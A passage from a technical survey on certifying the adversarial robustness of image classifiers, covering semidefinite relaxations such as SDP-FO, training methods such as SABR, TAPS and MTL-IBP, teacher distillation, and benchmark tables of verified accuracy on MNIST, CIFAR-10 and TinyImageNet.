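On the adversarially trained network, the enormous computation gained about ten percentage points over the fast bounds. It still fell 27 points short of what the exact solver proved, so most of the looseness came from the relaxation rather than the shortcuts in the fast bounds. On the network with certified training, all the methods gave nearly the same results. The exact solver was not a general solution either, because it left many images undecided after an hour on the first two networks, which had only 200 hidden neurons.

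In a second experiment, the team used ten images per dataset to find the largest radius each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. These factors may overstate how loose the relaxation is, because PGD can miss adversarial examples at smaller radii.

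This "convex relaxation barrier" matters when the network is fixed. Salman and colleagues did not regard it as an argument against certified training, which had succeeded with even looser interval bounds. Besides the errors from unstable neurons and their growth with depth, they attribute the barrier to how the relaxation bounds each neuron, which ignores relationships between neurons in the same layer. Branch and bound can remove the errors from unstable neurons, and semidefinite relaxations take those relationships into account.

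Researchers have since made other attempts to get past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced tighter inequalities for single neurons, and a fast verifier using them beat the best possible result under the triangle relaxation. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extended the barrier to relaxations that treat several neurons jointly.

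### Writing the ReLU with products

The semidefinite approach comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. All three later worked on SDP-FO. Their starting point is that z = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, and z(z − x) = 0.

The equation forces z to equal either 0 or x, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Products can also express the limits on a variable. If x lies between l and u, then (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

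Nothing has been relaxed so far, so the problem is as hard as before. The next step replaces every product with a new variable. These variables form a matrix P, which has one row and one column for the constant 1, for each input and for each neuron. Each entry stands for the product of its row and column variables, so all the conditions above are linear in the entries of P. The remaining difficulty is requiring the entries to be products of one set of numbers. The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that P is positive semidefinite, meaning that for any weights c₁, c₂, …, the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼPᵢⱼ is not negative. True products always satisfy this, because the sum is then the square of a number. Maximising a linear function under such a condition is a semidefinite programme (SDP), a convex problem that standard software can solve.

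The semidefinite relaxation's condition on P links the neurons, whereas the triangle relaxation lets each neuron's output vary independently once the input is fixed. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same pair as in the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − a − b. On the square of radius 1, the true maximum of a + b is 2 and the triangle relaxation allows 3. The semidefinite relaxation allows 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so the margin is at least 0.08, which proves robustness without splitting the problem into cases. The semidefinite relaxation proves robustness up to a radius of about 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the triangle relaxation and 1.25 for exact verification.

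For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from having many neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a layer of m neurons with d inputs, random weights of −1 or +1, and an output that sums the neurons. With inputs between −1 and 1, the linear bound on the output is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m equals d, the ratio between the two bounds grows in proportion to √d.

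Their experiments used three MNIST networks that had been trained with other methods, at radius 0.1 and on 1,000 test images. The first had four layers and was trained adversarially. Its accuracy under attack was 91%. The semidefinite relaxation verified 82%, while the linear relaxation verified none with the same interval limits for the hidden neurons. The second was the two-layer network from the same group's earlier work on certified training. The new relaxation raised its best guarantee from 65% to 80% without changing the weights. The third had been trained with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, and even its verified accuracy rose, from 78% to 80%.

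However, the method required a lot of computation. Each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, and the networks had at most 500 hidden neurons. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and perform better on pictures, had too many neurons for the solver to handle.

### How SDP-FO bounds the margin

Raghunathan and colleagues used an interior-point solver, the standard type of software for semidefinite programmes, which needs memory proportional to n⁴ and time proportional to n⁶ for a network with n neurons. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that such a solver would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations (its inputs and neuron outputs together). SDP-FO solves the same relaxation with memory proportional to n. It is a first-order ("FO") method, which means it uses only gradients, as neural network training does.

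It begins with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights for the conditions that the network must satisfy. The two-neuron network shows how they work. In the real network, a(a − x₁ − x₂) and b(b − x₁ + x₂) are both zero, so subtracting any multiple of them changes nothing. For any λ > 0,

a + b = a + b − λa(a − x₁ − x₂) − λb(b − x₁ + x₂).

Now ignore the ReLUs and let a and b take any values. For fixed inputs, the right-hand side has a largest value, which calculus gives as

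1/(2λ) + x₁ + λ(x₁² + x₂²)/2.

Since both inputs lie between −1 and 1, it follows that

a + b ≤ 1 + λ + 1/(2λ).

Allowing more values of a and b can only raise the maximum, so this bound is valid for every positive λ. Setting λ = 2 gives 3.25, which is worse than the triangle relaxation, and λ = 1 gives 2.5, which just fails to prove a positive margin. The best choice, λ = 1/√2, gives 1 + √2, the semidefinite bound.

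SDP-FO does the same for a whole network. Dathathri and colleagues bound the rival's lead, which is the margin with its sign reversed, so a negative upper bound proves robustness against that rival. The algorithm first computes rough limits for each activation with a cheap method, and rescales the activations to lie between −1 and 1. It then combines the rival's lead with all the conditions, each weighted by a non-negative multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian, which is quadratic in the list x of all N activations:

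L(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½ xᵀH(λ)x.

Here λ is the list of multipliers, c is a number, g is a vector and H is a matrix. When x comes from a real run of the network, L is at least as large as the rival's lead. Any upper bound on L over the box is therefore an upper bound on the lead.

In the two-neuron example we could maximise the quadratic by hand, but for a large network even this is hard. SDP-FO bounds it with eigenvalues. Put a 1 in front of the activations to form the vector v = (1, x), and combine g and H into one matrix M, so that L = c + ½ vᵀMv. Next, choose non-negative numbers κ₀, …, κ_N and place them on the diagonal of a matrix diag(κ). If diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue, then

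vᵀMv ≤ κ₀v₀² + … + κ_Nv_N² ≤ κ₀ + … + κ_N,

where the last step holds because no entry of v exceeds 1 in size. The rival's lead is then at most c plus half the sum of the κs.

The condition on the eigenvalues would be expensive to enforce at every step, so SDP-FO corrects for violations instead. Let e be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ). If e is negative, adding −e to every κ raises all the eigenvalues by that amount, and the condition holds again. This gives a bound for any non-negative λ and κ:

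f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½ Σᵢ (κᵢ + max(0, −e)).

The algorithm lowers f by gradient descent and resets any negative multiplier to zero. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the minimum of f equals the value of the earlier semidefinite programme, so the new form loses no precision. Every non-negative λ and κ gives a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop as soon as f is negative, even if it has not reached the minimum.

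### Finding the eigenvalue without storing the matrix

Computing a gradient of f requires the eigenvector for e. With 10,000 activations, M has about 100 million entries, and f may need more than 100,000 gradient steps. SDP-FO therefore uses the Lanczos method, which estimates extreme eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from repeated matrix-vector products, without needing the matrix itself.

Deep-learning software can compute such products directly. The Lagrangian consists of ordinary passes through the layers and simple operations on individual neurons, and M contains its first and second derivatives. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, gives g in one backward pass. To multiply H by a vector, the software computes the gradient of L, takes its dot product with the vector and differentiates again. This takes about twice as much computation as a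 normal forward and backward pass. The whole computation runs on graphics processors, and the core of the program is about 100 lines long.

Lanczos only approximates the smallest eigenvalue, and its estimate can be too high but, apart from rounding, never too low. An overestimate could make the correction to κ too small, and the program might then certify a false property. SDP-FO therefore recomputes e with an exact eigendecomposition after the last gradient step and reports only the resulting bound. On one large convolutional network this took five minutes, compared with about 0.1 seconds for 200 steps of Lanczos. The exact routine also works on the full matrix, so memory use is linear only during the search. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even one exact decomposition may be infeasible for larger networks, and suggest replacing it with high-confidence error bounds for Lanczos.

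SDP-FO used existing mathematics. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer objected that researchers had used first-order methods for semidefinite programmes for nearly two decades. The published paper credits that work and presents its contribution as applying the ideas to neural networks efficiently.

### What SDP-FO could verify in 2020

Dathathri and colleagues compared SDP-FO with a linear relaxation on the same 500 test images for each network. CNN-A and CNN-B are convolutional networks with about 10,000 and 20,000 activations. "Mixed" training gives equal weight to ordinary and adversarial losses, and "wide" means training at a radius of 4.4/255, about twice the test radius.

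| Dataset and radius | Network and training | Clean | Attack | SDP-FO | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | Fully connected, ordinary | 98.0% | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Fully connected, adversarial | 98.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN-A, adversarial | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-A, mixed | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
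| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-A, mixed, wide | 67.8% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-B, adversarial | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-B, adversarial, wide | 72.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% | 20.4% |

The most striking improvement was on the MNIST version of CNN-A, where verified accuracy rose from 0.4% to 87.8%. From the linear relaxation alone, one would have concluded that the network had almost no robustness, but its true robust accuracy was at most 7.4 percentage points above the proved 87.8%. On CIFAR-10, SDP-FO raised the verified accuracy of the CNN-A network with mixed training from 5.8% to 39.6%. Later verifiers improved on these first results for the same networks.

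The preliminary limits mattered a lot on the fully connected networks. On the adversarially trained one, the 2018 semidefinite verifier had certified 82%. SDP-FO reached 83.0% when it used interval limits for the hidden neurons, as the older verifier did, and 91.2% with the tighter CROWN limits. The difference in limits helps explain why two methods for solving the same relaxation gave results more than five points apart on another network, which the same NeurIPS reviewer had asked about. When Dathathri and colleagues used identical relaxations on ten images, the bounds from SDP-FO were on average only 0.10 worse than those from the exact solver, compared with a gap of 0.80 between the exact solver's bound and the result of the attack. So on this small network, most of the looseness came from the relaxation rather than the approximate solver.

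Computing time remained a serious limitation. Verifying an instance on one graphics processor took up to 15 minutes for a fully connected network and up to three hours for a convolutional one, although most instances finished sooner. At three hours each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than three years on one processor.

The bounds also became looser as the networks grew. With training near the test radius, the gap between attack accuracy and verified accuracy was 13.4 points for CNN-A and 31.2 points for CNN-B. With wide training, the gaps were 7.8 and 16.0 points. Part of the difference between the networks could come from their training, since CNN-B's was purely adversarial and CNN-A's was mixed. But Dathathri and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the gap kept growing with network size. They concluded that, although larger networks would fit in memory, verifying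 them would require a better relaxation or a better way of solving it.

Five years later, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, still considered semidefinite verifiers too computationally demanding for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. They used the semidefinite relaxation to derive a linear bound that adds only one parameter per layer and can be used in fast linear verifiers. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, it raised verified accuracy from 2.5% to 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. However, that result is for ℓ₂ perturbations, where the sum of the squared pixel changes is limited. Existing linear verifiers give especially loose bounds for these perturbations because they first enclose the ball of permitted images in a much larger box.

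### A verifier cannot make a network robust

The main objection to this approach is that even a perfect verifier can only certify the robustness a network already has, and ordinary training produces very little. When Gowal and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network, its accuracy fell to about 72% at radius 0.1 and to 0.43% at radius 0.2. On their reduced version of ImageNet, the attack succeeded on every image at radius 1/255, so no verifier could have certified any of them.

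The 2020 table reflects this. Only one of its networks had ordinary training, and the team tested it at half the radius used for the other MNIST networks. Even so, the attack reduced its accuracy from 98.0% to 46.6%, and SDP-FO verified 28.0%. The impressive figures all come from networks with at least some adversarial training. In practice, verifying networks "as they were trained" has therefore mostly meant verifying adversarially trained networks.

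This weakens the argument about production pipelines, because adversarial training also requires changing the pipeline and slows every training step. The choice of adversarial training also depends partly on the verifier. Dathathri and colleagues report that training at a larger radius makes networks easier to verify at a smaller one, whichever verifier they use. For CNN-A with mixed training, the larger radius raised SDP-FO's result by 8.2 points and the linear relaxation's by 21, but lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points. Accuracy under attack rose by only 2.6 points, so most of the gain came from easier verification rather than a measured increase in robustness.

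At larger radii, adversarial training may not produce enough robustness to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained CNN-A network had an attack accuracy of 30.6%, and SDP-FO verified 18.0% on a sample of 100 images. Certified training had already reached a verified accuracy of 33.06% by 2019, so this network could not have matched it even with an exact verifier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to adversarial training, which benefits from larger networks. Gowal and colleagues cite an attack accuracy of 47.04% for the best adversarially trained network then known, although against a fairly weak attack. But SDP-FO's bounds become loose on larger networks.

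The argument for freedom in training holds up better against the objection. Adversarial training is designed to make a network robust, not to suit a particular proof method, and CNN-B kept a clean accuracy of 80.3% with it. The value of that freedom depends on how much of the network's robustness a verifier can prove.

The objection is also weaker for properties that ordinary training already provides. A variational autoencoder is a generative model in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Dathathri and colleagues trained one on MNIST in the ordinary way and tested whether small changes to the code could spoil the reconstruction. The squared difference between the original and the reconstruction had to stay below 40.97, the median squared distance from a digit to the nearest digit with a different label. The researchers measured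 the change to each latent number in units of the standard deviation the encoder assigns to it.

This requirement is quadratic in the decoder's output, so linear verifiers need a further relaxation to handle it, but SDP-FO can handle it directly. Interval bounds verified half of the 100 test cases at a radius of about 0.01 standard deviations, and SDP-FO verified half at about 0.5. Up to 0.1 standard deviations, SDP-FO's results nearly matched those of the attack, so a tighter verifier could have proved little more. Each case took up to seven hours, plus about two hours for an exact eigendecomposition. The experiment showed that SDP-FO could verify a generative network with ordinary training. Proving robustness to learned changes such as lighting also requires verifying the decoder together with a classifier that takes its images as input, which the experiment did not do.

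## Training partly for verification, then verifying with search

Interval training leaves so few unstable neurons that branch and bound has little left to split, while adversarial training usually leaves so many that the search runs out of time. A third approach trains a network mainly to withstand attacks and makes it just verifiable enough for branch and bound to finish the proofs. Most of the best results for ReLU networks now come from this approach.

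### Fewer cases to search

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) developed an early version of this approach in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, aiming to design a network and its verification together. They found that the difficulty of verification depends strongly on weight sparsity, the share of weights that are zero, and on ReLU stability. Each neuron that training makes stable can halve the number of cases for an exact solver. Greater sparsity alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and greater stability then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

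Later methods usually encourage sparsity with an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, times a small constant, to the loss. The penalty also keeps intervals narrow, because smaller weights widen them less.

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, trains with adversarial attacks on a network's hidden layers. It computes a relaxation of the values that a hidden layer can take, searches the relaxation for a point that the later layers misclassify, and trains those layers on that point. Some points in the relaxation correspond to no permitted image, so the later layers also learn to handle the relaxation's errors.

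IBP-R, which De Palma and others published in 2022, uses ordinary attacks on the image, but over a larger region than the one to be verified. It adds a penalty on unstable neurons:

L(f(x_adv), y) + λ Σⱼ uⱼ|lⱼ|.

Here x_adv is the image the attack found, λ sets the penalty's strength, and the sum runs over the unstable neurons, whose inputs have interval bounds lⱼ < 0 < uⱼ. The triangle relaxation of such a neuron has area uⱼ|lⱼ|/2, so the penalty shrinks the set of impossible values that the relaxation allows. In the two-neuron network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the sum is 8. Halving the weights inside the ReLUs reduces the sum to 2.

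At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, both methods did much better than interval training. COLT reached 78.4% clean and 60.5% verified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for interval training with the short warm-up. At 8/255, interval training had the higher verified accuracy, at 34.97% compared with about 27.5% for COLT. Small and large radii seemed to need different methods.

### Intervals around an attack point

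Müller and colleagues found a method that worked at both radii. SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions, computes interval bounds over a small box around an attack point and ignores the rest of the ball. For each training image, it first runs PGD to find a harmful image x_adv. It then takes a box of radius τε, where τ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and centres it as close to x_adv as it can while keeping the box inside the ball. The loss is

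L_SABR = L(−m(x′, τε), y),

where x′ is the centre of the box and m(x′, τε) contains the interval lower bounds on the margins over the box. With τ = 0 the box is a single point and SABR becomes adversarial training. With τ = 1 the box fills the whole ball and SABR becomes interval training.

In the two-neuron network, if the attack on the square of radius 1 finds the corner (1, 1), where the margin has its minimum of 0.5, the centre of the box is (1 − τ, 1 − τ). Within the box, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 2τ, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.5 − 2τ. For τ = 1 this is −1.5, as before. For τ = 0.1 it is 0.3, which lowers the loss from 1.70 to 0.55 and greatly reduces the pressure to weaken the network's response to its input.

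In a deep network the benefit is greater, because interval widths grow more than proportionally with the size of the starting box. When Müller and colleagues compared networks trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3.67% of the ReLUs in the SABR network were unstable, compared with 1.18% after interval training and 65.5% after adversarial training. On individual images, 35.9% of the SABR network's ReLUs were active, compared with 26.2% after interval training and 36.5% after adversarial training. SABR preserved most of the activity that interval training suppresses and still left few neurons for branch and bound to split.

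They also measured how similar each method's gradients were to those of ordinary training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. The similarity was 0.81 for SABR with τ = 0.05 and 0.56 for interval training, so the SABR objective conflicted less with clean accuracy.

### A training loss that is no longer a bound

The SABR loss is not a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD can miss the worst image. Suppose PGD starts at (−0.5, 0) in the two-neuron network. Both ReLUs receive −0.5 and return zero, so the margin is flat there and the attack does not move. With τ = 0.1, both ReLU inputs stay negative throughout the small box, and the interval bound on the margin is 2.5. The network trains on a loss of 0.08, although the true worst-case loss on the square is 0.47.

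The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier proves them for the trained weights over the whole ball, regardless of the loss used in training. A misleading training loss can produce a network that is fragile or hard to verify, but the verifier will then fail to certify it, so its verified accuracy will be low.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, argue that sound losses such as the interval loss reduce accuracy because they penalise a network for errors that no permitted image can cause. A loss that is sometimes too low but closer on average to the true worst-case loss should leave the network more capacity for correct predictions.

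Their method, TAPS, divides the network into two parts. Intervals pass through the first part and give a box Z that contains every value its outputs can take. PGD then searches Z for the point that most favours each rival class. If g is the second part of the network, the loss is

L_TAPS = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(dᵢ)), with dᵢ ≈ max { gᵢ(z) − g_y(z) : z in Z },

where the sum runs over the rivals and PGD estimates each maximum separately. The intervals overstate the range of the hidden values and the attack understates the harm they can do, so the two errors partly cancel. The complete objective multiplies this loss by the ordinary interval loss, because the finished network has to be verifiable as well as robust.

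Training the two parts together requires the derivative of the attack point with respect to the ends of the box Z, because the first part affects the loss only through those ends. This derivative is not well defined, so Mao, Müller and colleagues prescribe one. For each hidden value, an attack point at the lower end of its interval moves fully with that end, a point a quarter of the way across moves half as much, and a point in the middle does not move. The same rule applies at the upper end.

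TAPS can only reduce errors that arise after the split. It doesn't help in the two-neuron network, because the intervals already lose the connection between the neurons in the first layer. A variant called STAPS also reduces the earlier errors by starting from SABR's small box. In tests on a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of interval training's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's.

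### Mixing the two losses

The next step was a simplification. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, suspected that the details of SABR and TAPS mattered less than having one adjustable number that could move training from attacks to interval bounds. Their method MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

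L_MTL = (1 − τ) L(f(x_adv), y) + τ L(−m, y).

The first loss comes from the attack and the second from interval bounds over the whole ball. CC-IBP instead averages the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. If the attack finds the worst corner for the two-neuron network, its loss is 0.47 and the interval loss is 1.70. With τ = 0.1, MTL-IBP then gives 0.60, CC-IBP 0.55 and Exp-IBP 0.54.

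De Palma and colleagues call such a family of losses expressive. An expressive loss equals the adversarial loss at τ = 0 and the verified loss at τ = 1, and rises continuously in between. SABR also meets this definition. If an attack always found the worst image, every expressive loss would be a sound upper bound, but no practical attack guarantees that.

Raising τ moves training from adversarial towards certified. Clean accuracy falls steadily, while verified accuracy under branch and bound may first rise and then fall. At low τ the network is accurate, but the verifier leaves many images undecided. A higher τ lets more proofs succeed but makes the network misclassify more images. The best τ is larger for a less precise verifier.

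The best value of τ also depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, it was around 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. Such a small weight can still matter, because interval bounds on a deep network may be so wide that the verified loss is far larger than the adversarial loss.

The published results on CIFAR-10 show how the methods developed:

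| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Verified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Verified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with short warm-up | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |

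The last four rows differ little, and De Palma and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning directly on the test images, so the exact order means little without a comparison under equal tuning. The improvement was larger on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. At radius 1/255, CC-IBP reached 38.61% clean and 26.39% verified accuracy, compared with 28.98% and 22.16% for STAPS. When De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR on the same images, it performed about as well as their own losses, which supports their view that the choice of τ matters more than the form of the loss.

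The rest of the training recipe matters too. Fan and Li tried the MTL-IBP loss with τ = 0.5 in 2021, as a baseline inside a layer-by-layer procedure like COLT's. Intervals verified 26.22% of the images at 8/255. With the same loss and τ, De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61%, which they attribute partly to the starting weights and penalties of Shi and colleagues.

They also tested the idea behind TAPS that a closer estimate of the worst-case loss gives a better network. Nobody can compute that loss exactly, so they used the bound obtained by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class on 100 images held out from training. The value of τ that best balanced clean loss against this bound did not always give the training loss closest to the bound. The best networks had trained on losses above the bound at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The sample is small, but the result is evidence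 against treating an accurate estimate as the goal.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network as well as to predict the correct labels. The teacher has the same architecture as the student but is trained adversarially, which gives it high clean accuracy and makes it very hard to verify. An interval term in the student's loss keeps the student verifiable.

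De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Write tᵢ for the teacher's features on the unaltered image. For each student feature, the method computes two numbers, pᵢ and qᵢ. Both are weighted averages that give weight 1 − τ to the feature's value on the attacked image. The remaining weight τ goes to the feature's lower interval limit over the ball for pᵢ and to its upper limit for qᵢ. The loss, called CC-Dist, is

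L_CC-IBP + β Σᵢ max { (pᵢ − tᵢ)², (qᵢ − tᵢ)² },

where β is 5 divided by the number of features. The added term is small only if the student's features stay close to the teacher's under attack and, to the extent that τ requires, throughout the computed intervals.

De Palma verified the networks with OVAL, a branch-and-bound program, using bounds from α,β-CROWN and allowing at most 600 seconds per image. The table gives averages over six training runs, with plain CC-IBP as the starting point. The last row uses the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet.

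| Dataset and radius | Clean, no teacher | Clean, CC-Dist | Verified, no teacher | Verified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Every figure improved clearly except verified accuracy at 8/255, where the difference is within the variation between runs. The teacher's robustness mattered. In a single run at 2/255, a student with an ordinarily trained teacher had almost the same clean accuracy as one with an adversarially trained teacher, but its verified accuracy was 62.52%, lower than with the adversarially trained teacher (64.60%) or with no teacher.

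Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's predictions. Their method, AD-CERT, keeps the interval half of MTL-IBP and replaces the adversarial half:

L_AD-CERT = (1 − τ) KL(P_teacher(x₀) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + τ L(−m, y).

P stands for the probabilities a network assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student has to give an attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Melis and colleagues prove that this amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, a larger margin between the correct class's score and the others always lowers the loss, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog"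 10%, the loss is lowest when the student's scores for the two differ by log 8, or about 2.1.

They verified with α,β-CROWN, allowing 400 seconds for branch and bound and 1,000 seconds in total per image. The closest baseline is MTL-IBP, whose results they quote from *CTBENCH*, where Mao and colleagues used the same software library.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, MTL-IBP | Clean, AD-CERT | Verified, MTL-IBP | Verified, AD-CERT |
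|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% | 99.25% | 98.37% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% | 98.85% | 93.90% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% | 79.21% | 64.41% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% | 53.69% | 35.41% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% | 40.06% | 27.73% | 28.19% |

The gains in verified accuracy are consistent but small. The large gain in clean accuracy on TinyImageNet may not come from the teacher, since De Palma reached 41.20% without one by using MTL-IBP with a smaller τ. Verified accuracy was lower in that case, at 26.37%.

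Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in their own setup. At 2/255, it had higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT (81.04% against 79.21%) but lower verified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). De Palma had reported a verified accuracy of 64.60% for CC-Dist, so the rerun probably understates the method's performance. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and concede that more tuning, including of the teacher, could narrow the gap. The retrained CC-Dist network also withstood AutoAttack on more images than AD-CERT did (69.97% against 68.38%), so its lower verified accuracy is due more to images the verifier could not settle than to a measured lack of robustness.

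With both methods, the teacher still has much higher clean accuracy than the student at the larger radius, 8/255. De Palma's teacher reached 78.16% and its student 55.13%, while the figures for AD-CERT were 73.55% and 53.69%. De Palma's teacher also did better than its student under AutoAttack, with 41.62% against 36.80%, but the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the 500 test images tried.

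### What the search time buys

The main objection to this approach is that its results depend on long verification runs. The AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about seven hours to train and three days to verify. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to check each input in a real-time system. Such checks must use fast bounds, which verify far fewer images on a network trained with a small τ. The reported scores also depend on the verifier and its time limit.

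Supporters can reply that the search helps recover clean accuracy. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of box sizes and verified each with three methods. On the networks trained with full-sized boxes, intervals and branch and bound gave nearly the same verified accuracy, so extra search helped little. As the boxes shrank, clean accuracy rose and the share of images that intervals could verify dropped quickly. The share that branch and bound could verify rose at first and fell only when the boxes became too small. Developers with a strong verifier can therefore choose more accurate networks that they would reject if they had only a weak one. At 2/255, SABR had 12.4 percentage points higher clean accuracy and 10 points higher verified accuracy than interval training with the short warm-up.

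At 8/255, the gains in the same comparison are only 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points of verified accuracy. Skipping search also lowers verified accuracy less there, since intervals alone verified 34.61% for MTL-IBP with τ = 0.5, which is within a point of the method's best result with branch and bound. On TinyImageNet and the reduced ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues exceeded all earlier verified accuracies even without a complete verifier, so part of the progress comes from better training rather than long searches.

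## How much stronger verifiers recover from networks not trained for them

In 2020, SDP-FO proved much more robustness on adversarially trained networks than linear bounds did. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, CNN-B, it still certified only about half of the images that withstood attack. Researchers have kept using SDP-FO's test networks because the weights are fixed, so any gain must come from the verifier. On most of these networks, verifiers now certify nearly as many images as withstand attack, but they still prove almost no robustness on deeper networks trained the same way.

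### Seven small networks and 200 images

The benchmark consists of seven convolutional networks that Dathathri and colleagues trained for the SDP-FO paper. One classifies MNIST digits and is tested at a radius of 0.3. The other six classify CIFAR-10 images and are tested at 2/255. The 87.8% that SDP-FO verified on an MNIST network was for a radius of 0.1, so it is not comparable. CNN-A has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, with 6,244 ReLUs in its CIFAR-10 version. CNN-B has 16,634. In the network names, "Adv" means adversarial training, "Mix" means a mix of ordinary and adversarial training, and a final "4" means training at the wider radius of 4.4/255.

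*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that SDP-FO would need 5,400 GPU-hours for 200 images. It therefore quoted SDP-FO's published results and ran the other verifiers on the first 200 test images, which have become the standard sample. Each of these images counts for half a percentage point, and the SDP-FO results come from a larger sample, so a difference of a point or two between SDP-FO and a later verifier means little. The samples are similar overall, though, because where *Beta-CROWN* and the SDP-FO paper both report attack accuracy for the same CIFAR-10 network, the figures are within two points of each other.

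*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to newer verifiers. The table shows verified accuracy, with accuracy under PGD attack as the upper bound. The Clip-and-Verify column is for the method combined with BICCOS.

| Network | SDP-FO (2020) | β-CROWN (2021) | GCP-CROWN (2022) | BICCOS (2024) | Clip-and-Verify (2025) | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
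| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 43.4% | 70.5% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 39.6% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 39.6% | 41.5% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 32.8% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
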